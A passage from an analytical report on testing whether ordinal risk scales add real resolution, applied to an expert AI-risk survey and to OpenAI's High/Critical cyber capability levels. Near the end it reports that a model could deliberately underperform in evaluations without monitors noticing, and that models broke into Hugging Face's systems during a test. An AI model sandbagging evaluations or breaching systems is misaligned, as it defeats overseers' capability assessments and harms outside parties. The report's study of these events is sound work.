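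One of niplav's examples confirms this. For four forecasts of 80%, 40%, 65% and 99%, the formula predicts, without using the outcomes, that noise with a width of about 1.23 will worsen the score by the chosen threshold of 0.01. niplav's searches found a width of about 1.26. On real data, the width was about 1.19 for the forecasting site Metaculus and 1.50 for the Good Judgment Project's surveys. The Metaculus figure is lower mainly because its forecasts were closer to 50%, though niplav reads it as a sign of greater precision. Using the Brier score doesn't solve the problem, since adding noise directly to the probabilities raises that score by the variance of the noise, whatever the outcomes are.

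A useful test has to disturb the link between ratings and outcomes while leaving the ratings themselves alone. Shuffling does this.

### Splitting "high" into two levels

Suppose a panel has rated 100 scenarios "high", and 30 of them happened. The organiser splits the level into "high" and "very high", with 50 scenarios on each. Of the scenarios rated "high", 12 happened (24%), and of those rated "very high", 18 happened (36%). The variance between the two levels is:

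0.5 × (0.24 − 0.30)² + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.30)² = 0.0036

This is the resolution gained within the old level. It looks like a success, since "very high" scenarios happened half as often again. But a random split raises measured resolution too, as the first section explained. The average variance from random labels is:

chance variance = (levels − 1) × r × (1 − r) / (N − 1) = 0.3 × 0.7 / 99 ≈ 0.0021

N is the number of scenarios, and r is the share that happened. On average, chance alone would therefore produce more than half of the apparent gain. The usual test for comparing two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.19.

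The formula also shows why longer scales look better than they are. Each additional level adds the same amount of meaningless resolution, however the scenarios are divided. Assigning these 100 scenarios to ten levels at random would give a measured resolution of about 0.019 on average, compared with only 0.04 for the real two-level scale in this report's first example.

### The shuffling test

The analyst can measure the effect of chance by shuffling the fine ratings within each coarse level. In the example, the analyst keeps all 100 scenarios in the old "high" group, reassigns the 50 "high" and 50 "very high" labels at random, and counts the events under each label. After several thousand shuffles, the analyst checks how often the random labels separated scenarios with events from those without at least as well as the raters' labels did.

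At least 18 events fall under "very high" in about 14% of shuffles, or 28% if equally uneven splits in the wrong direction also count. The 28% is higher than the 0.19 above because the usual test treats the counts as if they could take fractional values, which matters with only 30 events. Counting only one direction is reasonable if the organiser predicted it beforehand, and the label "very high" surely implies that prediction. Either way, the result is compatible with chance.

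The same test works for a whole scale. Here are invented results for 200 scenarios on a ten-level scale, with 20 scenarios on each level. Each row contains the two fine levels that would merge into one level of a five-level scale:

| Five-level scale | Events on the lower fine level | Events on the upper fine level | Event rate after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 17.5% |
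| 3 | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25% |
| 4 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 57.5% |

The five merged levels clearly track outcomes, because the event rate rises at every step. Using all ten levels raises resolution by 0.002, from 0.030 to 0.032, but random splits would have added about 0.005 on average. The upper fine levels contain 33 of the 61 events, and shuffling the fine ratings within each row puts at least 33 events in them about a quarter of the time. There is no good evidence here that the raters could distinguish more than five levels.

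Shuffling keeps the number of scenarios on each level the same, so a rater can't score better just by using more of the scale. The test assumes that outcomes within a coarse level are independent. If eight scenarios all depend on whether one company releases a certain model, they may all happen together, and the analyst should count them as closer to one scenario than eight. With several raters, the analyst can average their fine ratings for each scenario and then shuffle the averages. Shuffling each rater's ratings separately would count each outcome once per rater, so 25 raters would turn one outcome into 25.

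### How many scenarios are enough

A failure to beat chance means little if the test was too small. Suppose the true event rates really are 24% and 36%. With 50 scenarios on each level, the analyst has only about a 26% chance of getting a significant result, so Lewis's warning applies with full force. For an 80% chance, the organiser needs about 230 scenarios per level:

n = (1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)) + 0.84 × √(r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)))² / (r₂ − r₁)²

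Here r₁ and r₂ are the two event rates, r is their average, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detection. Some other cases show how quickly the number grows:

| True event rates | Scenarios needed on each level |
|---|---|
| 24% and 36% | about 230 |
| 27% and 33% | about 915 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Halving the gap in risk between two levels quadruples the number of scenarios needed to tell them apart. In the last row, where harms are rare, it takes thousands of scenarios to confirm even that one level has twice the risk of its neighbour.

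Testing all the levels of a scale together reduces the number of scenarios needed from about 460 for each coarse level to about 460 in total, if every coarse level splits about equally well. That is still a lot for AI. Open Philanthropy's questions had produced 69 outcomes after about four years, and a panel with that many would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a gap of 12 percentage points.

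An organiser who predicts the direction of the effect can use a one-sided test, which cuts the number of scenarios needed from 230 to about 180. Calibration questions near the middle of the probability range avoid the worst numbers in the table, but they resemble catastrophes less. For most AI risk panels, an outcome test will not prove that the finer levels add resolution.

### Correcting the estimate

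A p-value doesn't tell the organiser how large the gain is. The correction by Ferro and Fricker, described earlier, estimates this by subtracting the part due to chance. For the split of "high", the formula is:

corrected gain = raw gain − Σ (nₖ / N) × rₖ(1 − rₖ) / (nₖ − 1) + r(1 − r) / (N − 1)

The raw gain of 0.0036 falls to about 0.0015. The formula divides by zero when a level has only one scenario, so the analyst may need to merge some sparse levels of a long scale before applying the formula.

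Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that no correction can remove the bias completely. They also note that the ordinary estimate of resolution can be too low or too high. It will be slightly too low if the levels separate events from non-events almost perfectly, because resolution then nearly equals uncertainty, which a sample underestimates on average. Few risk panels will separate events from non-events that well.

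Even a real difference between the levels may not help anyone predict new scenarios. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, the standard calculation overstates how well forecasters could score by recalibrating, because it uses the same outcomes to set each level's probability and to score it. The analyst can avoid this by leaving out one scenario at a time, calculating the event rates from the others and scoring the one left out.

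| Method | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score using the same scenarios | 0.2100 | 0.2064 |
| Brier score, leaving out one scenario at a time | 0.2143 | 0.2149 |

With this check, the split makes predictions slightly worse. The true rates may well differ, but 50 scenarios per level give such rough estimates that a single rate of 30% predicts at least as well. The organiser could keep both levels for future data collection but tell readers to treat them as one for now.

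### Accounting for differences within a level

If the raters gave probabilities, the analyst can also calculate the loss from merging without counting chance differences as gains. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that the usual three parts of the score don't add up when a level contains several different probabilities. Two more terms are necessary, and together they give the value of the distinctions inside the level:

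value of the finer probabilities = 2 × covariance − variance

The covariance measures how much the probabilities and outcomes move together within the level, and the variance measures how much the probabilities differ from one another. Suppose the raters in the example gave 25% to the scenarios they called "high" and 35% to those they called "very high". The covariance is 0.003 and the variance is 0.0025, so the finer probabilities improve the Brier score by 0.0035 compared with giving every scenario 30%.

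If the events in both groups had instead happened 30% of the time, the covariance would be zero and the value would be −0.0025. Unlike ordinary resolution, this measure can go down when raters make distinctions that don't match the outcomes, because it subtracts the variance each distinction adds, and only a close enough match with the outcomes can offset that. The measure still varies by chance, so the analyst needs the shuffling test too. The probabilities must also come from the raters, because the bias returns if the analyst picks 24% and 36% after seeing the results.

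Stephenson and colleagues added this value to resolution and tested the result on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the tropical Pacific would be warmer than average. The true Brier score was 0.19. With only a few levels, the usual three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score. Including the two extra terms removed the discrepancy and made resolution depend much less on the number of levels. A function published by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center calculates these terms, as well as Ferro and Fricker's correction.

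### Letting the outcomes choose the levels

Analysts can also avoid choosing the coarse levels themselves, since an arbitrary choice can change the results. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, against how often it rained, and got drastically different graphs with 9, 10 and 11 equal levels.

They recommend isotonic regression, which finds the event rates that best fit the outcomes without ever falling as the rating rises. An analyst can do this by hand. The analyst lists the levels in order, merges any level whose event rate is no higher than that of the level below it, and recalculates the rate for the merged level. This is repeated until each level has a higher event rate than the one below it.

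In the ten-level example above, the event rates are 5%, 15%, 10%, 25%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 40%, 60% and 55%. Levels 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so they merge at 12.5%. Levels 4 and 5 merge at 22.5%, levels 7 and 8 at 42.5%, and levels 9 and 10 at 57.5%, which leaves six groups.

The shuffling test found no good evidence that the raters can tell more than five levels apart, although isotonic regression left six groups on the same data. Isotonic regression keeps any rise in the event rate, however small. Even if all ten levels had the same true rate, isotonic regression would still leave nearly three groups on average by chance (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10 ≈ 2.9).

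The number of groups also depends on how noisy the outcomes are. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, prove that noisier outcomes produce fewer groups on average, in a model where each outcome is a true value plus random noise. In their illustration, 100 correctly ranked cases form 46 groups at one noise level and 13 when the noise is ten times as large. A small number of groups may therefore reflect unpredictable events rather than poor raters, especially with yes-or-no outcomes, which are very noisy.

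Isotonic regression is more useful for finding which levels to merge. In another set of the Niamey forecasts, 52 weather simulations could produce 53 different probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that every forecast from 17% to 38% belonged in one group, where it rained 12.5% of the time, and every forecast from 40% to 81% in another, where it rained 48.1% of the time. These boundaries are uncertain with only 86 forecasts, so they add bands calculated by resampling. An analyst should also look at the observed rate at each level before merging, because the method assumes that higher ratings mean more risk. If the top level contained safer scenarios than the one below, isotonic regression would merge the two levels and hide the reversal.

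### Scoring ordered outcomes

The tests so far need a yes-or-no outcome, but severity has several levels. Reducing it to "at least 100 deaths, or fewer" treats 101 deaths like a million. The ranked probability score uses the whole scale:

ranked probability score = Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², summed over every level k except the last

Fₖ is the probability the rater gave to an outcome at level k or lower, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome was at level k or lower and 0 otherwise. Ferro and colleagues (2008) explain that the score is a Brier score in which each category includes all lower categories.

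Suppose an incident turns out to be a 3 on a five-level severity scale. One expert gave 20% to level 3 and 80% to level 4, and another gave 20% to level 3 and 80% to level 5. The Brier score, which treats each level separately, is 1.28 for both. The ranked probability score is 0.64 for the first expert and 1.28 for the second, because the second put 80% on a level two steps from the outcome rather than one.

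The analyst has to keep the outcome levels fixed when comparing rating scales. Ten outcome levels have nine boundaries to score and five have four, so the total score is usually higher on the longer scale even if the forecasts are no worse. One group of raters can use five levels and another ten, but the organiser should record outcomes for both groups on the same set of levels.

Raters who give a single level instead of probabilities can still be tested. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* treats resolution as the difference between the score for always forecasting the base rate and the score for forecasting each level's own event rate. The same subtraction works for other scores. With the ranked probability score, it gives the sum of the Brier resolutions at each boundary between outcome levels.

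For example, if an event means that at least one person died, the 50 "high" scenarios had 12 events and the 50 "very high" scenarios had 18, which gives a resolution of 0.0036 as before. If at least 100 people died in 2 of the "high" scenarios and 8 of the "very high" ones, the rates at this boundary are 4% and 16%, which adds another 0.0036 for a total of 0.0072. Random labels would produce about 0.0030. Counting the deadliest incidents separately makes the evidence for the extra level look stronger than it did in the yes-or-no test, but that improvement depends on only ten scenarios.

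## Applying the checks to AI risk ratings in use

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is well suited to these checks because its data are public. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks, from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts. Each expert rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, so environmental harm had 34 raters and lack of transparency had 163.

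### Spreading 100 points over five levels

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran much of the study, has published the question the experts answered. They had to judge how likely each level of harm was over the next five years if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Each expert divided 100 points among negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic harm, rather than choosing one level.

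One expert on discrimination gave 70 points to "substantial" and 30 to "severe". The mean severity is then:

mean severity = Σ k × pₖ = 3 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.3

Here k is the level number and pₖ is that level's share of the points. If the expert could have picked only one level, they would presumably have picked 3, and nobody would have known that they saw a 30% chance of something worse.

There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 whole points among five levels, and they produce 401 different means. If people use only multiples of ten, as this expert did, there are 1,001 ways and 41 means. Answers on a five-level scale can therefore still be very fine, and false precision can come from the points rather than the levels. An analyst could round every answer to the nearest ten and see whether the order of the 24 risks changes. If it doesn't, the finer point values aren't affecting the ranking.

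Experts can use points to express uncertainty about which level is right, but not to separate outcomes within a level. "Catastrophic" starts at just over a million deaths and includes human extinction, so an expert who fears two million deaths and one who fears extinction may give identical answers. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own panel's figures for "catastrophic" are often above 10%. A sixth level would help readers compare the two sets of figures, but more points would not.

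### What the mean hides

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity. The last column counts the experts who claimed expertise in each one:

| Risk | Mean severity | Probability of catastrophic harm (95% interval) | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 84 |
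| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 71 |

Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean severity, but the experts put 8.7 percentage points more probability on "catastrophic" for dangerous capabilities. Moving 8.7 points up from "severe" would raise the mean by 0.087, yet the two means differ by only 0.05. The experts must therefore also have put more probability somewhere at the lower end for dangerous capabilities. Moving a point from "minor" to "negligible" lowers the mean by as much as moving one from "severe" to "catastrophic" raises it.

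Comparing risks by their mean ratings would be reasonable only if the steps between levels were equally large. If a typical substantial outcome kills 10 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 10 million, the expected death toll is about 2.2 million for dangerous capabilities and 1.3 million for false information. The levels below catastrophic contribute less than 10,000 to either total. Competitive dynamics has the same mean rating as dangerous capabilities, but its expected toll is about 1.7 million.

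MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the results, plots the mean against the combined probability of substantial, severe or catastrophic harm. This probability doesn't depend on the spacing of the levels. But it counts an accident with one death the same as a global disaster, so a reader who cares about catastrophes still needs the probability of catastrophic harm by itself.

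The 21.5% is also easy to misread. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, a guide to the online results, describes such figures as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but experts could split 100 points between levels, and the figure is the average number of points they gave to "catastrophic". Every expert might have given it 21.5 points, or about a fifth of them might have given it all 100 and the rest none.

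An interval of 16.9% to 26.4% from about 120 people implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have answered well below the average and some far above it. The published interval shows how precisely the study estimated the panel's average, and it would keep narrowing with more raters even if they never agreed.

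### Testing the order of the top five

The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap between 16.9% and 18.1%. It's tempting to conclude that the two risks can't be told apart, but the overlap doesn't settle it. A better test looks at the difference:

standard error ≈ (top of interval − bottom of interval) / 3.92

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard errors of the two averages are about 2.4 and 2.3 points, and the standard error of their difference is 3.4. The gap of 8.7 points has an interval of roughly 2 to 15 and a p-value of about 0.01, which is fairly good evidence that the panel's averages differ. For dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, the gap is 4.9 points and the p-value is about 0.16.

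These calculations treat the two groups of raters as unrelated, but many experts rated both risks. If experts who rate one risk high also tend to rate the other high, part of the error cancels when the two are compared. If all 68 experts who rated competitive dynamics had also rated dangerous capabilities, with a correlation of 0.7 between their answers, the p-value would fall from 0.16 to about 0.04. The published intervals don't show how the two sets of answers are correlated, so the analyst needs the individual answers.

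The resampling method used for known-order pairs would account for this overlap between the groups. The analyst would resample the 272 experts, keeping each person's ratings together, and rank the 24 risks by catastrophe probability in each resample. The analyst would then count how often each risk reaches the top five and how often it ranks above each of the others.

The published intervals give a rough idea of what to expect, if we again treat the groups as unrelated:

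| Dangerous capabilities compared with | Gap (percentage points) | Share of resamples in which dangerous capabilities would rank higher |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 | 55% |
| Power centralisation | 3.5 | 81% |
| Competitive dynamics | 4.9 | 92% |
| False information | 8.7 | over 99% |

The order of the top two risks is close to random. With 24 risks there are 276 pairs, so even if no risks differed, about 14 pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. An analyst who picks out the most striking gap should allow for the number of comparisons.

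The mean severities are even harder to separate. If experts' individual means have a standard deviation of 0.7, a gap of 0.05 would need about 1,500 raters per risk to reach significance. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the order of the top five by mean severity.

Resampling can't correct for the choice of raters. Different people rated different risks, which creates the same problem as in the training section's example of Ann and Ben, where a harsh rater and a lenient one rate different scenarios. Specialists in dangerous capabilities may be more pessimistic in general than specialists in false information. Comparing only the ratings of experts who judged both risks would help.

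The study also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. Power centralisation and dangerous capabilities were also in the top five, but competitive dynamics and false information weren't. Overreliance on AI was eighth on this list and twentieth by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside experts' fields may stand out to them for other reasons, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

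None of this measures reliability, because in the second and third rounds experts saw their earlier answers already filled in and could leave them unchanged without effort. Stable ratings therefore don't show that experts would have given the same answers from scratch. Everyone had also read the same comments from other experts, along with AI-generated summaries of them, so agreement statistics should use the first-round ratings.

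The closest thing to a repeated item is a pair of risks that happen to overlap heavily, dangerous capabilities and weapons. The researchers say an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to either. The two have the same mean, and their catastrophe probabilities differ by half a point. That's reassuring, but it's only one pair, and the same experts may have rated both and kept their answers consistent.

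### What the mitigation ratings show

The experts also rated each risk in a world where organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53. A typical fall of 0.44 is like moving 44 of the 100 points down by one level.

These scenarios resemble known-order pairs, since sensible precautions should reduce a risk. The panel ordered all 24 pairs correctly. The effect sizes range from 0.73 to 0.84, close to this statistic's large-sample maximum of about 0.87, so for each risk, most experts must have lowered their rating.

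But the same people rated both scenarios, so the expected order was obvious and getting it right shows little. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because people may feel they ought to lower their answer by a noticeable amount. The description of the precautions was deliberately short, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a licensing law.

The ratings fell by similar amounts across the risks, which is a reason to doubt that the panel could tell which risks precautions would reduce most. On average, about 96 people claimed expertise in each risk. If their individual reductions had a standard deviation of 0.4, and precautions helped equally against every risk, the 24 average reductions would still span about 0.16 by chance. The actual range was 0.17. The experts may have been applying a general rule, such as "take off about half a level".

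The catastrophe probabilities differ more. Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to about 7%, while power centralisation fell only from 18.0% to about 11%, so the gap between them grew from 1.4 points to about 4. Experts gave plausible reasons, such as that the companies developing AI are also best placed to benefit from it. However, Saeri and colleagues warn that risks with higher ratings had more room to fall, and that the design can't separate this effect from a belief that precautions work better against some risks.

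Pairing each expert's two ratings still helps, because subtracting one from the other removes that expert's general harshness. The analyst can resample these differences to test whether the ratings for two risks fell by different amounts. A future study could measure how much of the fall comes from seeing both scenarios by showing each expert only one, chosen at random. If the average fall shrank from 0.44 to 0.2, for example, more than half of the original fall would have come from seeing both scenarios.

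### Anchors that don't match

The severity scale has anchors for ten kinds of harm. An earlier section suggested comparing the rows of such a scale, and deaths and financial losses are the easiest to compare:

| Level | Deaths start at | Financial losses start at | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Severe | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
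| Catastrophic | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The exchange rate is steady and then falls by a factor of ten, because "severe" covers a factor of 10,000 in deaths but only 100 in money. The rate would stay at $1 million only if catastrophic losses started at $1 trillion.

It would have been worse if the researchers had not changed the survey after six experts tried it out. "Catastrophic" originally started at $10 billion, which implies $10,000 per death. Some testers pointed out that certain risks already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. But the "severe" level still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell under no level.

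An expert who sees a 20% chance that the worst loss will fall in this gap could assign those 20 points to either "severe" or "catastrophic", depending on how they read the scale. That shift is larger than the 8.7-point difference between dangerous capabilities and false information. Saeri and colleagues decided against another level because it would have made the survey more demanding, but extending "severe" to $100 billion would have closed the gap while keeping five levels.

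Uncertainty over whether to rate the annual loss or the five-year total may have affected experts' answers. One expert on discrimination wrote that even with precautions, it would be hard to keep the cost below $20 billion a year. That annual loss falls between "severe" and "catastrophic", but the five-year total reaches the bottom of "catastrophic". Another expert asked whether the harm meant all the damage from a biased system or only the damage beyond what would happen without AI. Using ten levels would not have resolved either ambiguity.

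Harms without a natural unit are harder still. A privacy breach that affects more than a million people counts as "severe", the same level as several hundred thousand deaths. The instructions told experts to use the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so the kind with the most lenient anchor can decide the rating. The researchers also suspect that a permanent authoritarian regime is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both death tolls count as "catastrophic".

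The scale also had no row for harm to AI systems, although their welfare was one of the 24 risks. Experts had to adapt the human rights row, and several said their ratings reflected this confusion. Saeri and colleagues sensibly left AI welfare out of their main charts. They propose a separate Delphi study to agree on anchors, which seems a better use of experts' time than splitting the existing levels.

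### Why the panel agreed most at the ends

The experts also used a single level from 1 to 5, or "don't know", to rate how vulnerable groups such as AI users and developers are to each risk, and how responsible they are for addressing it. They reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of group and risk with a median vulnerability rating of 5, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable but disagree about groups in the middle of the scale.

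Part of this pattern probably comes from the scale and the consensus rule. The study gives three versions of this rule, all of which require at least 90% of ratings to be within one level of the median. The version in the methods section also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, the one in a supplementary file requires more than 50%, and the one in the chart captions has neither condition.

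Suppose raters are equally noisy everywhere, with errors of 0.8 levels:

| True vulnerability | Within one level of the median | Exactly on the median |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 94% | 47% |
| 5.0 | 97% | 73% |

With the shortest rule, raters reach consensus on both cases. With either of the longer rules, they reach it only on the second, although they are no better at judging that case. Because 5 is the top of the scale, a rater who overestimates a true 5 still has to answer 5, while one who overestimates a true 3 can answer 4. The study's pattern is therefore compatible with raters being equally unsure about everyone.

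Real disagreement may still contribute, since a panel split between 1 and 5 can also have a median of 3. The number of ratings at each level would show whether the panel was split. Consensus in this sense doesn't apply to severity, for which the researchers reported the average distribution of points instead.

### Why OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium"

AI developers also rate their own models on ordered levels. These ratings have more immediate consequences, because a level can decide whether a company releases a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI believed tracking these gradations would help it respond early to growing threats. It could release a model only if the risk remaining after safety measures was "medium" or below, and develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or below.

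The 2025 version has only High and Critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains in its change log that the lower levels "were not operationally involved" in the company's work. Under the 2023 rules this was true of the line between "low" and "medium", since OpenAI could release a model on either side of it. The line between "medium" and "high" did matter, and it remains as the line between High and everything below. In practice OpenAI went from four levels to three, counting the unnamed level below High.

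The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to dropping the lower levels because, as a scale from 0 to 4, the levels helped outsiders think about how dangerous a model was. That's a fair point about early warning. A model that moves from "low" to "medium" has come closer to the next threshold, and two reports of "below High" hide the movement. But test scores would show it in more detail than a second level below High could, so a company that drops a level should keep publishing the results behind it.

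Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a kind of level. In April 2026 it updated its post on its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to announce "tracked capability levels" for some types of risk. So developers haven't agreed on how many levels to use.

The meaning of "high" also changed. In 2023, OpenAI decided whether to release a model by rating the risk that remained after safety measures. Since 2025, it has rated what a model can do and judged separately whether the safeguards are good enough. "High" ratings from 2023 and 2026 are therefore not comparable. The rating no longer includes safeguards, which helps make sense of Fortune's (2025) description of the update as a willingness to release "high risk" models.

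### The evidence for "Critical"

In cybersecurity, the two levels have these definitions, slightly shortened:

| Level | The model can | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Safeguards before release, and before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and exploit them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |

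OpenAI first treated a model as High in this area in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it couldn't rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was Critical.

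OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test with 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

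This is strong evidence that Astra is more capable than its predecessor, but it's less clear that the evidence establishes the exact level. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and the definition isn't about known flaws. The expert tests fit the definition better, but the definition refers to "many" systems and flaws "of all severity levels". The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, so somebody had to decide that this was enough.

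OpenAI's framework says that such decisions rest on "holistic judgment" as well as test results. A group of OpenAI's leaders reviews the evidence, and the company's management makes the final decision. The framework allows outside evaluations and independent expert opinions but doesn't always require them. *Path to Astra* mentions outside testing of the safeguards but names no outside body that confirmed the Critical level.

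A blind second rating would be a simple check. OpenAI could remove the model names from its reports on Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and some earlier models, then ask outside security experts to assign each one a level. If they split evenly between High and Critical for Astra, the definition needs revision. If nearly all of them chose Critical, we would know that the distinction is repeatable, but not whether it's correct.

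Capability levels are easier to check than ratings of catastrophes, because testers can observe outcomes without waiting for a disaster. Outside experts could choose fifty well-defended systems, keep the list secret and let each model attack isolated copies of them. If models rated Critical broke into 60% and models rated High into 10%, the levels would clearly track a real difference. But only one model, Astra, has been rated Critical so far, so the test would compare Astra with its predecessors and provide little evidence about the level in general. It also wouldn't show how much more real-world harm follows from the extra capability.

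The evidence is weaker when a model falls short of a level. A successful attack proves that the model can carry it out, but a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach or that the model wasn't trying. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound because someone may later find a way to get more out of the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra, when told to, could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. A rating of "High" should therefore come with the estimated chance that the model is really Critical.

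### Did the level change anything?

The move to Critical did come with different actions. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, isolated its training systems more strictly and limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

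We can't tell how much the level alone would have changed, because at about the same time, in July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company described the stricter rules as part of a wider tightening, and not only as a response to the breach.

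The response also began before the rating was final. "We can't rule it out" worked like an extra level between High and Critical, with delays of its own. This makes sense when a mistake in one direction costs much more than a mistake in the other. A company should act when:

probability that the model is above the threshold × loss prevented if it is > cost of acting

If safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected loss of $400 million from a Critical model, they are worth having once the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 5%. Waiting until Critical is the most likely level would mean going without safeguards that were already worth their cost.

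People are also tempted to rate just below a threshold when crossing it has expensive consequences. One CVSS user mentioned earlier admitted to working backwards to a low score, and that person had much less at stake than a company with a finished product. The need for outside raters therefore grows with how much a level would cost the company that assigns it.

The response that a rating triggers can also change. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. To do this, OpenAI must say so publicly, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the competitor. A reader comparing "Critical" ratings from different years should check that they trigger the same response.

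### Levels that consist only of words

Some ratings aren't tied to numbers or actions. Suppose a developer's report on one model calls the risk from misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) "very low", and the report on the next model calls it "low". Readers will assume the risk has risen, but the new rating could reflect a small change in the evidence, a different author or a tenfold rise in risk.

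With no outcomes to test against, the developer could give ten outside reviewers the evidence on both models, without the ratings or names, and ask which model is riskier. If the evidence didn't really differ, nine or more reviewers would pick the second model only about 1% of the time. Eight of ten would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even a clear result would show only that the evidence for these two models looks different, since all ten reviewers read the same two files.

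The developer could also define the levels. "Very low" might mean a chance below 1 in 10,000 per year that the model contributes to a major disaster, and "low" a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Nobody can verify such numbers directly, but reviewers who disagreed about a rating would be disagreeing about the same claim. If the developer would release both models with the same safeguards, it could give them the same level and add a paragraph describing what had changed.

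### A rule for reporting

Organisers and developers can decide which levels to keep with one rule: offer a level only if it passes a check or triggers a different action. The check can be repeatable ratings together with correctly ordered pairs, or better still a difference in outcomes. Applied to the ratings in this section, the rule gives:

| Distinction | Has it passed a check? | Does it trigger a different action? | What to do |
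|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity of 3.49 or 3.44 | No | No | Report a tie |
| Catastrophe probability of 21.5% or 12.8% | Partly: the panel's averages probably differ | Not by itself | Report both, with intervals |
| OpenAI's old "low" or "medium" | No published test | No | Merge, but publish the test scores |
| OpenAI's High or Critical | Partly: Astra clearly beat its predecessor, but no blind second rating | Yes | Keep, and add outside raters |
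| "Very low" or "low" with no definitions | No | No | Merge, or define and test |

A level can be kept solely because it triggers a different action, since someone has to decide where the response changes even if the evidence is poor. That doesn't prove the line is in the right place. For example, Saeri and colleagues note that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, and 18 of their 24 risks were above that line with no new precautions. But they use 10% only as a reference point, and the interval for false information crosses that line, running from 8.9% to 18.1%. A regulator who wanted to act at 10% would have to decide beforehand whether to use the average or the top of the interval.

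The uncertainty belongs next to the rating, where people who read only the summary will see it. An entry for dangerous capabilities could read: "21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030; 95% interval for the panel's average, 16.9% to 26.4%; individual answers varied widely; about 120 experts; not tested against outcomes; roughly tied with weapons and cyberattacks." An entry for a model could read: "High; 30% chance it is Critical; two of five outside reviewers chose Critical; next test in three months."
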